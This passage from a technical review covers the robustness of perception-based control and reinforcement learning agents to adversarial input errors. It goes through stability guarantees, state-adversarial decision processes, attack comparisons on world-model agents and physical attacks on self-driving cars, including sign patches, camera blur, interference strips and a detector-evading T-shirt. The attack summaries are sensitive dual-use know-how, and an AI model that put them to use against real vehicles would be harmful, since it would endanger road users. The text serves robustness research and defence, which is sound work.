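Random errors do less damage because they partly cancel. If each error were η or −η with equal probability, the typical (root-mean-square) distance would be 0.7η/√(1 − 0.25), or about 0.81η. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models random errors of this general kind with Markov chains, which jump between conditions at random, and Wiener processes, which drift at random. It establishes stability for a class of driving systems and applies the result to adaptive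 cruise control. These models suit errors caused by fog or a poor detector, but not an attacker's errors, which don't average out.

The difference can reverse a design decision. Replacing the steering gain of 0.7 with other values gives these results:

| Steering gain | Next distance | Typical distance, random errors | Largest distance, worst-case errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9x − 0.3e | 0.69η | 3η |
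| 0.7 | 0.5x − 0.7e | 0.81η | 1.4η |
| 1.2 | −1.2e | 1.2η | 1.2η |

The gentle controller in the top row is the worst of the three against an attacker, because it corrects so slowly that old errors accumulate. An engineer who expects random noise would still choose it, since it reacts least to any one estimate. Low sensitivity in a single decision, as measured by the chain rule, does not guarantee low sensitivity over many decisions.

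So far the error limit has been the same everywhere, but estimators tend to get worse away from their training data. Suppose the training images came from the lane centre and the error limit grows with distance, so that |e| ≤ η + S|x|. Then, with the original gain of 0.7,

|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.7(η + S|x|) = (0.5 + 0.7S)|x| + 0.7η

If S = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.85, and |x| settles within 0.7η/(1 − 0.85) = 4.67η, more than three times the earlier limit. The estimation error can reach η + 0.5 × 4.67η = 3.33η, although it never exceeds η at the lane centre.

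If S = 0.8, the multiplier is 1.06, and an attacker can push x up without limit by always making the car seem closer to the centre than it is, by the full amount allowed. With η = 0.1 metres, the car is more than a metre off after 11 steps and more than 10 metres off after 39. x stops having a limit when S reaches 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. At S = 0.7 the limit is 70η, which is 7 metres here and too large to keep a car on the road.

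A different controller can help. With a gain of 1.2 and S = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.96 and the limit is 30η. But no fixed gain reduces the worst-case effect of errors in this example below 1.2η, so none works when S is above about 0.83. A system that is unstable without control needs reasonably good estimates, however well its controller is designed.

### A guarantee for perception-based control

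Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem about systems with cameras. Their work belongs to control theory, and the controller is a designed linear one, with no reinforcement learning. The state x (the usual letter in that field) follows known linear dynamics:

next x = Ax + Bu + Hw

Here u is the action and w is a disturbance. The image o depends on the state x in a complicated, unknown way. A learned estimator g uses the image to estimate part of the state, such as position. The matrix C selects that part of the state, so the estimator's error is e(x) = g(o) − Cx.

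They assume that this error function is slope-bounded around the training data. For any state x within a radius r of a training state x_d,

‖e(x) − e(x_d)‖ ≤ S‖x − x_d‖

If the error at every training state is at most R₀, the error at x is at most R₀ + S‖x − x_d‖. This is the growing error limit from the lane example, with R₀ in place of η. The assumption is weaker than ordinary smoothness (a Lipschitz condition) because it compares each state only with a training state, not every nearby state.

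For any chosen error tolerance, the safe set contains all the states close enough to a training state for the limit to stay within the tolerance. With R₀ = 0.1 metres, S = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.3 metres, the safe set extends 0.4 metres from each training state. To estimate S, Dean and colleagues sample densely around each training state, take the steepest slope they find, and add an allowance for the gaps between samples. The number of samples needed rises quickly with the number of dimensions. A grid with 10 points per dimension needs 100 points in two dimensions and 10,000 in four.

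There is an obvious circularity here. The estimates are good only if the system stays near its training data, and the system stays near its training data only if the estimates are good. Theorem 4.2 of the paper gives a condition under which both hold. Let Φ be the largest deviation that a sustained estimation error of size 1 can cause in the closed loop, and let d be how far the system would stray from the training data with perfect perception. Then

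‖x − x_d‖ ≤ d + Φ‖e‖ and ‖e‖ ≤ R₀ + S‖x − x_d‖

where the norms now stand for the largest value over the whole run. Substituting the inequality for ‖e‖ into the one for ‖x − x_d‖, and collecting terms, gives

‖x − x_d‖ ≤ (d + ΦR₀)/(1 − SΦ), provided SΦ < 1

The proviso makes the loop a contraction: each trip round it, from estimation error to deviation and back to estimation error, multiplies the error by less than 1. The deviation must also stay within the radius r where the slope bound holds. Rearranging that requirement gives the condition in the theorem:

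Φ ≤ (1 − d/r)/(S + R₀/r)

In the lane example Φ is 0.7(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1.4, so S has to be below 1/1.4 = 0.714, the same threshold as before. With S = 0.5 and d = 0, the condition holds if r is at least 4.67R₀, which is the limit found earlier. The same algebra limits the estimation error to (R₀ + Sd)/(1 − SΦ). (The printed theorem leaves out the S in the numerator, but the steps of its proof lead to this version.)

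A designer can add this condition when choosing the controller, but a controller that is less sensitive to measurement errors generally follows its planned route less closely. Waypoints far from the training data or far from each other use up more of the allowance.

Dean and colleagues describe a class of systems for which the condition cannot be relaxed, even though arguments that multiply worst cases together are often needlessly pessimistic. For these systems, if SΦ reaches 1, some error function with slope S stops the system from settling at its target. Their example is a double integrator, a point mass whose controller sets its acceleration, with a standard controller. A particular estimator may still behave much better than this worst case.

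They tested the method on synthetic images and on dashboard views from the driving simulator CARLA. The synthetic images, 64 by 64 pixels, showed a blurry white circle on a black background, and a linear map estimated the circle's position. For the CARLA images, 800 by 600 pixels, they tried a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images and a visual odometry method that compares each image with about 200 stored ones. In all three cases, the estimation error grew with distance from the training data, roughly as the slope bound assumes.

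They then ran each system 200 times with their controller and with two standard ones that did not account for this growth. Their controller kept the system near the training data. With the standard controllers, the system drifted away, the estimates got worse, and both perception and control failed. CARLA supplied realistic images for these tests, but the car moved as a double integrator, which is not a realistic model of driving.

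The most important limits here are that the dynamics must be linear and known, which rules out most of the tasks people use reinforcement learning for, and that the error must be a function of the state, so the same position always produces the same image and the same error. If an attacker changes pixels, the error at one position can be anything within η and can differ at every step.

If a perturbation can add at most a fixed amount to the error anywhere in the region, the argument still holds once that amount is added to R₀. Dean and colleagues mention that many of their results extend to image noise to which the estimator has a bounded response. Such a bound is difficult to prove for a deep network. They estimate S by sampling clean images, which does not show how large the error could be on the worst perturbed image.

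### Treating the estimate as if it were true

Most two-part agents treat the estimated state as correct, which control theorists call certainty equivalence. In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) studied how much this worsens control in a system with known linear dynamics.

They first warn that a low average estimation error does not guarantee stability. In their example, an unstable one-dimensional system has an estimator that is perfect throughout an interval except at one point, where it outputs zero. It also outputs zero everywhere outside the interval. The average error inside the interval is zero, yet they construct a planned route, entirely inside the interval, that takes the system to the bad point. The missing correction there sends the system to the edge of the interval, the estimator keeps outputting zero, and the state grows forever.

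They therefore require a limit on the error at every point. Given one, the extra cost of certainty equivalence, compared with perfect perception, is at most

(largest estimation error) × (sensitivity of the closed loop to measurement errors)

as long as the errors are too small to push the system out of the region where the limit holds. The cost here is the largest deviation or control effort over the run, so this is a product rule like the chain rule, applied to the whole run.

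Worst-case accuracy needs a lot of data. Dean and Recht analyse an estimator that averages the labels of similar training images. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the extra cost shrinks as T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of training samples and p the number of measured dimensions. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data for a position on a plane (p = 2) and 1,024 times as much for a full position and orientation in space (p = 6). A neural network may do better in practice, but it has no comparable proof.

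*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to nonlinear systems with known dynamics. It passes each image through a large pretrained vision network, compresses the result to a few numbers, and fits an error bound that varies with the state. It then plans a route and a controller together, so it can steer towards places where perception is more accurate. In a simulated car with overhead images, it broke a safety constraint in 1.6% of runs, compared with 6.5% for a certainty-equivalent controller. In simulations of a quadrotor and a humanoid, neither controller broke any safety constraints.

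So certainty equivalence is sometimes adequate when nobody is attacking. The guarantee in VISION-SLS depends on the fitted error limit, which is most reliable near the data used to fit it. The remaining 1.6% may come from errors beyond that limit. The tests used bounded noise and did not include an attacker who could alter pixels.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Control theory gives exact results for simple dynamics. For reinforcement learning in general, the standard model is the state-adversarial Markov decision process. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced this model, which is an ordinary decision process plus a set B(s) of false states that the attacker may report when the true state is s. The attacker picks a false state ŝ from B(s), the policy chooses an action based on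 ŝ, and the next state depends on that action and the true state s.

Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy turns out to be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's action is the choice of false state, and the attacker's reward is the agent's with the sign reversed. The agent's expected return under the worst attack satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

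The false state ŝ appears only in the policy term π(a|ŝ), while the rewards and the next-state probabilities p depend on the true state s. In a small problem, repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for V converges to the true worst-case value. The minimum accounts for later steps, so this attacker will pass up damage now to do more later.

Zhang and colleagues also limit how much value an attack can destroy:

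loss of value ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D

R_max is the largest possible absolute reward. D is the largest change that any allowed false state can make to the policy's action probabilities, measured as total variation distance, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). If D is 0, the attacker can't change the agent's behavior and so can't reduce its reward.

The limit is numerically very weak. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of R_max · D is 19,802. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can never exceed 100, so the limit is uninformative unless D is below about 0.005. For a deterministic policy, D is 1 if the attacker can flip the action in even one state. If a car brakes below 20 metres, the attacker can always do this in a state close enough to that threshold. The result has been more useful as a reason to train policies whose action probabilities change little under attack.

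### Why there may be no best policy

An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is best from every starting state and depends only on the current state. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show that neither property is guaranteed under attack.

In state 1, action B earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action A earns nothing and leaves the agent in state 1. In states 2 and 3, action A earns 1 and moves the agent to the other of those two states, while B earns nothing. The attacker may report any state at any time, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

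Without an attack, the best policy plays B in state 1 and A elsewhere, and its return is 100. Under attack, its return is zero, because the attacker can always report a state that makes the policy choose the wrong action. A policy that ignores the reports and flips a coin every time has an expected return of 50 from any starting state. A policy that always plays A gets 100 from states 2 and 3 but zero from state 1.

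No policy that acts only on the current report can match the best of these policies from every starting state. To get 100 from state 2 or 3, the agent must play A whatever the report, since the attacker can send any report there. But an agent that always plays A gets 0 from state 1, where choosing by coin flip gets 50. The designer has to decide which starting states matter more, and the resulting policy may include random actions.

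Li and colleagues think this problem arises mostly in rare states. They argue that in most states, the true and perturbed states call for the same best action. The exceptions lie close to where the best action changes, and these take up little of the state space. Li and colleagues prove that if the attacker can never change which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack, so robustness does not reduce normal performance.

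The states where the best action changes take up little volume, but a car cannot avoid them. It crosses the braking threshold on every approach, and an attacker can wait for it to do so. A better reason to worry less about these states is that two actions are often almost equally good there, so one wrong choice does little harm. For example, braking one step late on an empty road is harmless. But one wrong choice can do serious harm where the value drops suddenly, such as at the last point from which the car can still stop.

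### When the attacked input is the interface

Zhang and colleagues describe their attacker as a model of worst-case errors in measurement or state estimation, so their framework suits two-part agents. For an attacker who perturbs the image, B(s) is the set of all estimates g(o + δ) within the budget ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. If several images can show the same state, for example in sun and in rain, B(s) must include the estimates from all of them.

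This set lies inside a ball of radius η around the true state. Using the whole ball is simpler and never understates the damage, but it may overstate it a lot. For example, an attacker might be able to move the estimated position or the estimated speed by the full amount, but not both with a single perturbation. If the attacker can forge messages at the interface, B(s) contains every state, as in the three-state example.

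The same paper shows directly that small errors at the interface can greatly reduce a policy's performance. Zhang and colleagues attacked policies that controlled three simulated walking robots using exact states instead of images. The attacker could change each component of the state by at most 0.075 (0.05 for one robot), after the components were scaled to comparable ranges. The strongest attacks cut the average scores from 3,168 to 734, from 4,620 to 914 and from 5,271 to 884. With random errors within the same limits, the average scores were 2,915, 4,480 and 5,648.

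An estimator's errors may be small enough for a policy to work in normal use and still be more than large enough for an attacker to exploit. However, these attackers could choose every component of the false state freely, and an attacker who has to work through a camera and a real estimator might not be able to produce the same combination.

### What memory adds

The agent in the three-state example can't remember earlier reports. Memory can help, because the attacker's false states have to fit together over time.

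Suppose no distance estimate is ever off by more than 3.5 metres. The agent estimates that a stationary car is 25 metres ahead, drives 10 metres towards it, and then estimates a gap of 21 metres. The new estimate alone puts the gap between 17.5 and 24.5 metres. The old estimate, minus the 10 metres driven, puts it between 11.5 and 18.5 metres. Only a gap between 17.5 and 18.5 metres fits both, so an agent that should brake below 20 metres ought to brake, even though its latest estimate is 21.

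In that case the attacker had shifted the estimate down by about 3 metres and then up by about 3. If the attacker had shifted it up by 3 metres both times, the estimates would have been 31 and then 21 metres, and the older one would not have helped expose the attack. Memory exposes changes in an attack much better than it exposes a constant bias.

The agent in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) uses a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, to produce a set of possible true states from past observations and actions. Its pessimistic Q-learning takes this set into account. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) reports that policies with a recurrent network were more robust than policies without one when both were trained against a learned attacker.

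*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026), however, returns to the three-state example and proves that no policy is best from every starting state, even if it can use the whole history. For example, an attacker who sends the same report forever leaves the agent nothing to learn from. If the designer fixes the probabilities of the starting states, a best policy exists, and the paper gives an algorithm that approximates it.

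They applied the algorithm to 12 decisions of the Atari game Freeway, with two starting screens similar enough for an attacker to make the agent confuse them. The agent's value was 0.857 without an attack. Under attack, it was about 0.759 when neither the agent nor the attacker had memory and 0.817 when both did, so giving both memory recovered more than half of the loss.

The attacker can use memory too. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues designed, giving memory to both sides lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to zero. The attacker's best lies depend on the agent's first move, and an attacker without memory cannot adjust its lies to that move.

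Memory also keeps errors alive. A standard way to estimate a state over time is the Luenberger observer, which Dean and Recht use as an example. At each step it predicts the next state from a model of the dynamics, then corrects the prediction by some fraction of the difference between what it measured and what it expected. If the measurement is off by n, the observer's own error E changes as

next E = (A − LC)E + Ln

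The matrix L sets how much weight the observer gives to new measurements. Suppose the state is a single number, with A = 1.2 and C = 1. If L = 0.7, one measurement that is off by a metre causes an error of 0.7 metres, then 0.35, then 0.175. If L = 0.3, the first error is only 0.3 metres, but it shrinks by just a tenth at each step and is still 0.12 metres nine steps later. A steady measurement error of one metre eventually causes an error of 1.4 metres in the first case and 3 metres in the second. These figures match those for the steering gains, and for the same reason. An observer that gives less weight to new measurements also takes longer to correct the error from a false one.

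In a complete agent, the observer's error and the car's deviation both take time to decay. The observer passes its remaining error to the controller, which moves the car off course, and the car then needs time to return. A proof that the agent stays safe over several steps has to account for both. For a Luenberger observer, a designer can calculate from A − LC how quickly the error fades. A recurrent neural network has no such fixed rate, so researchers have to attack it at different moments and measure how long the effects last.

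## Which part of the agent is most damaging to attack

An attacker who can alter only the camera image can still choose which part of the agent to target. Each target requires a different loss, but the attacker alters the same pixels within the same perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues compared these attacks on world-model agents in the benchmark ARB4WM.

### Five attacks on world-model agents

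The four agents (Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro) belong to the Dreamer family. In each, an actor network chooses actions from the latent state, and a critic network predicts the return. The agents differ mainly in the training objective that shapes the latent state.

Each agent performed 20 simulated tasks. Ten came from MetaWorld, where a robot arm presses buttons or slides plates, and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite, where a simulated body balances, walks or reaches for a target. Each attack had a one-step and a ten-step version. Every result is an average over 20 runs.

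Zhang and colleagues summarise the damage as a normalised area under the curve, where lower values mean more damage. They plot the agent's score against the perturbation budget and divide the area under the curve by the area for a perfect score at every budget. For example, if an agent scores 900 out of 1,000 without an attack, and 500, 300 and 200 at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, the area under its curve is 0.04 × (700 + 400 + 250) = 54. A perfect agent's area is 120, so the result is 0.45.

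Four agents and 20 tasks make 80 pairs. The last column gives the number of pairs in which each attack did the most damage.

| Attack | What the perturbation tries to do | Most damaging in |
|---|---|---|
| Value suppression | Make the critic predict a low return | 32 pairs |
| Policy entropy | Make the choice of action more random | 28 pairs |
| Policy divergence | Move the action probabilities away from their unattacked values | 12 pairs |
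| Latent drift | Move the latent state as far as possible from its unattacked value | 4 pairs |
| Dynamics consistency | Widen the gap between the latent state the agent predicted and the one it infers from the image | 4 pairs |

The attack that causes the largest internal error is seldom the most harmful, but the differences in harm between attacks can be small. On the Control Suite, all five attacks greatly reduced R2-Dreamer's performance. It scored 0.350 under value suppression, 0.351 under policy divergence, 0.381 under policy entropy, 0.391 under latent drift and 0.421 under dynamics consistency, compared with 0.819 under random noise. Its scores on MetaWorld were further apart, ranging from 0.468 under policy entropy to 0.651 under dynamics consistency.

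Maximizing latent drift is rarely the best use of a perturbation budget. The chain rule suggests this is because the latent state contains a lot that the actor ignores. Standard Dreamer, for example, learns to reconstruct the whole image from it, including the background. The perturbation that moves the latent state farthest may therefore move it mostly in directions that don't affect the action.

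Value suppression was the most damaging attack even though the critic doesn't choose these agents' actions, so it must work through the latent state that the actor and the critic share. A perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate of the return probably makes the latent state resemble one in which something has gone wrong, and the actor then reacts to a problem that doesn't exist. For example, a walking robot may well stumble because it tries to recover from a stumble that didn't happen.

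Value suppression might harm a car less. In the earlier braking example, making the situation look worse only made the car stop early. ARB4WM measures lost reward, and most of its tasks have no equivalent of a safe stop. Value suppression could therefore rank lower if the attacker wanted a collision.

The count may also slightly understate how damaging latent drift is. The algorithm as printed starts each attack from the unaltered image, where the drift is zero and therefore at its minimum. The gradient there gives no direction except through random sampling in the latent state, so a one-step attack has almost nothing to guide it. Policy divergence has the same problem, but the other three attacks do not.

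World-model encoders are not supervised state estimators, so these counts apply only loosely to a two-part agent. The nearest equivalent of maximising latent drift is maximising the error in ŝ. An interface with a dozen named quantities has fewer irrelevant directions in which an attack can create error, but it still has some, such as the distance to a car too far ahead to matter. A test that only maximises estimation error could therefore make the agent look safer than it is, so testers should also attack the policy's output through the estimator. A proof based on the error radius η avoids this problem because η covers every perturbation within the budget.

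### The timing of an attack

On four of the Control Suite tasks, Zhang and colleagues also varied which frames the attacker could alter. The table gives the average score over the five attacks for two of the agents, leaving out random noise. The paper includes random noise in its own averages, which makes the attacks look milder.

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.52 | 0.44 |
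| First half of the run | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half of the run | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every 2nd frame | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every 4th frame | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every 6th frame | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Attacking every fourth frame did less damage than adding random noise to every frame, which left R2-Dreamer at 0.91 and Dreamer-InfoNCE at 0.87. Three clean frames in a row seem to be enough for these agents to correct most of the error in their latent state.

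Attacking the first half of a run did more damage than attacking the second half, although both attacks altered the same number of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to early errors that persist in the agents' memory. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler one. A walking robot knocked over early is on the floor with most of the run left, even if its memory recovers at once. Resetting the agent's memory halfway through would help to separate the two effects.

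A two-part agent whose estimator looks only at the current image would still show the physical effect, but not the memory effect. An agent whose estimator includes a Kalman filter or a recurrent network would show both.

### Which agents held up best

R2-Dreamer had the best average score on both sets of tasks, and Dreamer-Pro had the worst. The order varied by attack. On MetaWorld, for example, Dreamer-InfoNCE scored slightly higher than R2-Dreamer under dynamics consistency (0.656 against 0.651). R2-Dreamer is first and Dreamer second in a combined ranking that also counts timing and how much simple image filters help.

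Dreamer-Pro scored poorly partly for reasons unrelated to attacks. Zhang and colleagues call their scores "clean-normalized", but they divide every agent's score by the same constant rather than by that agent's own unattacked score. Dreamer-Pro averaged 859 out of 1,000 on the Control Suite before any attack, compared with 903 to 943 for the others, so its normalized score was lower from the start. It was also more sensitive to random noise, which reduced its normalized score to 0.597 while the other three stayed above 0.76.

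The paper suggests that the training objectives explain the order. R2-Dreamer's objective discourages redundancy among the numbers in the latent state, which may stop a single perturbation from changing many of them together. Dreamer-Pro's objective groups images around a set of prototypes, so a small change to an image near the border between two groups could move it into the wrong one. Neither explanation has much direct support yet. The 20 runs repeat only the evaluation, so they don't show whether a newly trained copy of the same agent would rank in the same place.

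Zhang and colleagues also computed perturbations on one agent and applied them to the other three, in a single task where an arm reaches for a target. Value suppression and policy entropy transferred best, and dynamics consistency transferred worst. Perturbations computed on Dreamer-InfoNCE did the most damage to other agents, and those computed on Dreamer did noticeably less. An attacker without the victim's parameters would therefore do better with some substitute agents than others.

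### Searching for stronger attacks

ARB4WM uses the same attack settings on every task, whereas *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best settings for each one. A language model proposes an attack method, a perturbation budget, a number of steps and several other settings. The search starts from settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour, tests them in complete runs, and uses the results to choose the next settings.

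Guo and colleagues measure the fraction of the unattacked score that the agent loses. The fraction can exceed 1 in games with negative scores, such as Pong, where an attack can turn a comfortable win into a heavy defeat. Their main target was DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer:

| Search method | 26 Atari games | 20 Control Suite tasks |
|---|---|---|
| WMAttack | 1.034 | 0.682 |
| A rival automated search | 0.497 | 0.319 |
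| Random search | 0.446 | 0.352 |

One game, Private Eye, inflates the Atari averages. WMAttack's result there was 7.146. Without that game, its average is 0.789, still well above the rival search's 0.418. WMAttack also took longer than the rival search, about 106 minutes against 77 on Atari and 120 against 55 on the Control Suite.

WMAttack's search included the perturbation budget, so it could outperform other attacks partly by choosing larger perturbations. In 14 of the 26 Atari games, the largest pixel change allowed in its best attack was 20 brightness levels or more. These figures therefore don't show how much damage a better search does at a given budget.

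Random search over the same options found only about half the damage, which suggests that a fixed attack, with settings chosen once and used everywhere, would also miss a lot. The table doesn't measure this directly because none of the three methods is a fixed attack. An agent that withstands a standard attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a different one.

The number of changed actions only weakly predicts the harm. In a task where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, WMAttack's chosen attack noticeably changed only 33% of the actions but removed 99% of the reward. In a task where a walking robot only has to stand, it changed 92% of the actions but removed only 15% of the reward. This is probably because the pendulum needs a few well-timed pushes, while the robot can stand up in many different ways.

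The attack methods available to WMAttack included one built to exploit weaknesses specific to world models, in both the latent state and the policy. This method reduced reward the most in 15 of the 26 Atari games, but the search selected it for only four games because its ranking penalises slow attacks. The comparison is rough because different methods used different budgets, but it suggests that the low counts for latent-state attacks in ARB4WM depend partly on how ARB4WM's attacks work.

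### From a fooled detector to a driving failure

Researchers have studied whether an attack that fools a car's perception network also makes the car do something dangerous. In the 2023 stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues, existing attacks fooled the detector, but the simulated car still stopped every time. Their additional experiments show how much this result depended on the car and the object.

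The result depended heavily on how hard the car braked. At 35 miles per hour with braking of 6 metres per second squared, one of the original attacks never made the car run the sign. With braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the same attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack works better.

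Wang and colleagues had more success with an attack on pedestrian detection than with attacks on stop-sign detection. They tested a patterned T-shirt that earlier researchers had designed to hide its wearer from detectors. The original design caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and redesigning it around the whole driving system raised this to 82%. Each condition had only ten runs, but the difference from the stop-sign result is too large to attribute to chance. The finding that fooling the detector doesn't cause a crash is therefore specific to the attacks and cars tested.

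Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested adversarial patches on four commercial car models. They computed the patches on public networks, stuck them on stop signs and speed-limit signs, and checked whether the cars still recognised the signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source network and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% when transferring them between research networks.

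They found that these cars commonly remember a sign and its location from the first detection until they have driven past it. To hide a sign, the attack must therefore succeed every time the car could detect it. If the car gets ten independent looks and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign on each, the chance of hiding it throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs only one success. If each of the ten looks has a 10% chance of producing a false detection, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

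Some hiding attacks had reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90%, but these fell to 6.6% or less, even for a white-box attacker, when the measure accounted for the car's memory. This memory also makes the car vulnerable to fake signs. The tests measured whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so they don't show how a car that brakes for signs by itself would behave.

Nobody has a general account of when a perception error affects driving. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a review of the field, notes a lack of research on why some attacks never cause a system failure. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives the stop-sign result as a central reason for testing attacks on physical hardware. It also cites an attack that did affect driving, in which Sato and colleagues used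 road-surface patches to make lane-centring systems steer out of their lane before a driver could react.

Most of these cars had trackers, sign memory and hand-written planners, and their driving policies did not come from reinforcement learning. The stop-sign results therefore probably understate the danger to a reinforcement learning policy that acts directly on each new estimate.

### Adding errors to one module at a time

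All these attacks enter through a sensor, so they can't fully distinguish weak perception from weak decisions. Tampering with only one module's output distinguishes them better. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this to Pylot, a modular driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They added random noise to one module's output in 100 scenarios that Pylot normally completed safely, and counted how often the system failed.

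| Module | What the noise changed | Small noise | Largest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Size or position of the boxes around detected objects | 3% of runs failed (10% noise) | 19% (50% noise) |
| Prediction | Expected paths of other road users | 1% (0.1 m) | 45% (1 m) |
| Planning | The car's own planned path | 3% (0.1 m) | 31% (0.5 m) |

The table's noise levels for perception can't be compared with those for prediction and planning, because nobody can say whether a box that is 50% wrong is a bigger mistake than a path that is a metre off. Perception therefore may not be the safest place for an error, although the table seems to suggest it is. Prediction and planning errors can be compared because both are measured in metres. With half a metre of noise, errors in the planned path caused failures in 31% of runs, and errors in the predicted paths of other road users caused failures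 in 17%. This makes sense, because the car drives along its planned path, whereas many prediction errors concern vehicles it will never meet.

Random noise also does less damage than an attacker could at any of these points. For example, the noise shifted the boxes around objects, but an attacker might make an object disappear. The experiment is more useful as a measure of how well the later modules tolerate ordinary errors, and they tolerate small ones well.

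*ReasonBreak* (2026) compares targets in a newer kind of driving model, which takes images and language as input and produces written reasoning and a planned trajectory. In closed-loop tests, attacks on the trajectory succeeded 72% of the time on Alpamayo 1 and 48% on its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. Attacks meant to change the meaning of the reasoning succeeded 48% to 62% of the time on Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% on Alpamayo 1.5. Attacking the final output, here the trajectory, again worked better, but success is defined differently for each target. Written reasoning is also a poor substitute for a state estimate, since it describes the model's decision as well as the scene.

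### Attacks on end-to-end driving agents

*AD²* tests two driving agents that have no separate perception module of the usual kind, Transfuser and Interfuser. Both combine camera images with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and both learned by imitating expert driving. The attacks targeted only the cameras. The attacker could not query the agents or see their parameters, and so was weaker than the attackers in ARB4WM.

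The paper simulates three attacks. One blurs the image, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another adds faint patterns, within an ℓ∞ limit of 4 or 8, that make object detectors detect objects that aren't there. The third adds coloured strips like those that electromagnetic interference can cause. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle.

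Blurring every frame cut Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13, with 11 collisions and three red lights run. Blurring every fourth frame cut it to 18, and blurring every eleventh frame, about twice a second, cut it to 36. In ARB4WM, attacking every fourth frame had little effect. The difference may arise because the blur is much more visible, or because a robot that misses a target can try again, whereas a single collision permanently reduces a driving score.

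The other attacks had erratic effects. With the smaller budget, adding false objects to every frame reduced Transfuser's score to 23, but adding them to every fourth frame reduced it to 1. Interfuser scored 74 with no attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, and 100 under some of the electromagnetic attacks. All the tests used the same 1,130-metre route, and each setting appears to have been run only once. For example, Transfuser's score of 36 is exactly what two collisions with vehicles on one completed route would give. The effect of heavy blur is large enough to show that it can severely degrade these agents' driving, but there are too few runs to rank the subtler attacks.

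The paper also introduces a detector, a small network that compares images from three cameras over two successive frames and classifies them as clean or under one of the three attacks. It correctly classified all 4,450 test examples, which came from a route not used in training. A much larger detector classified 98.1% correctly. Two methods that look for any kind of unusual image got only about 40% right and identified none of the false-object attacks.

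The detector got a perfect score on the same three attacks it had trained on, so the test doesn't show whether it would detect a fourth kind. The paper also assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. No one connected the detector to a driving agent, so there is no evidence yet that its warnings would prevent a crash.

### Modular and end-to-end systems under the same attack

None of these experiments tests modular and end-to-end driving systems under the same attack. The stop-sign study and *MoDitector* used modular systems, and *AD²* used end-to-end ones, with different attacks, routes and measures of failure. Comparing Transfuser's score of 0.13 with a modular car that never ran a stop sign would mostly show the difference between blurring a camera and putting a patch on a sign.

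The closest thing to a comparison is between the two agents in *AD²*, Interfuser and Transfuser. Interfuser also produces a map of nearby objects, which a hand-written safety controller uses to limit what the car may do, so it is a little more like a modular system. It scored higher than Transfuser under blur on every fourth frame (26 against 18) and on every eleventh (70 against 36). *AD²* attributes this to the safety controller. But Interfuser differs from Transfuser in other ways, including its slower driving, and one run per setting is too few for a firm conclusion.

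A fair comparison of modular and end-to-end drivers would train both on the same data and run both many times on the same routes, with the same limits on the attacker. The attacker would also have to optimise against each complete system, because an attack computed only on the modular driver's detector, like the original stop-sign attacks, would make the modular design look more robust than it is.

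## Proving that an attacked agent stays safe

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every perturbation within a budget. Wu and colleagues proposed the partially supervised framework for training two-part agents, and also gave the first method for proving that such agents stay safe under attack.

### What a safety proof has to show

The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change the observation o, but the safety rule applies to the true state s. A perturbation can affect a car's motion only by leading the policy to choose a different action. The proof therefore has to track the true state over time while allowing for an error in the estimate at every step.

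Bounds on the perception network's estimate of the state show which actions the policy might choose. A simulator then gives the next true state for each of those actions.

Let o(s) be the image that the agent would receive in state s without an attack, and let f be the rule that gives the next state. Under attack, the state changes as

next s = f(s, π(g(o(s) + δ))), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε at every step

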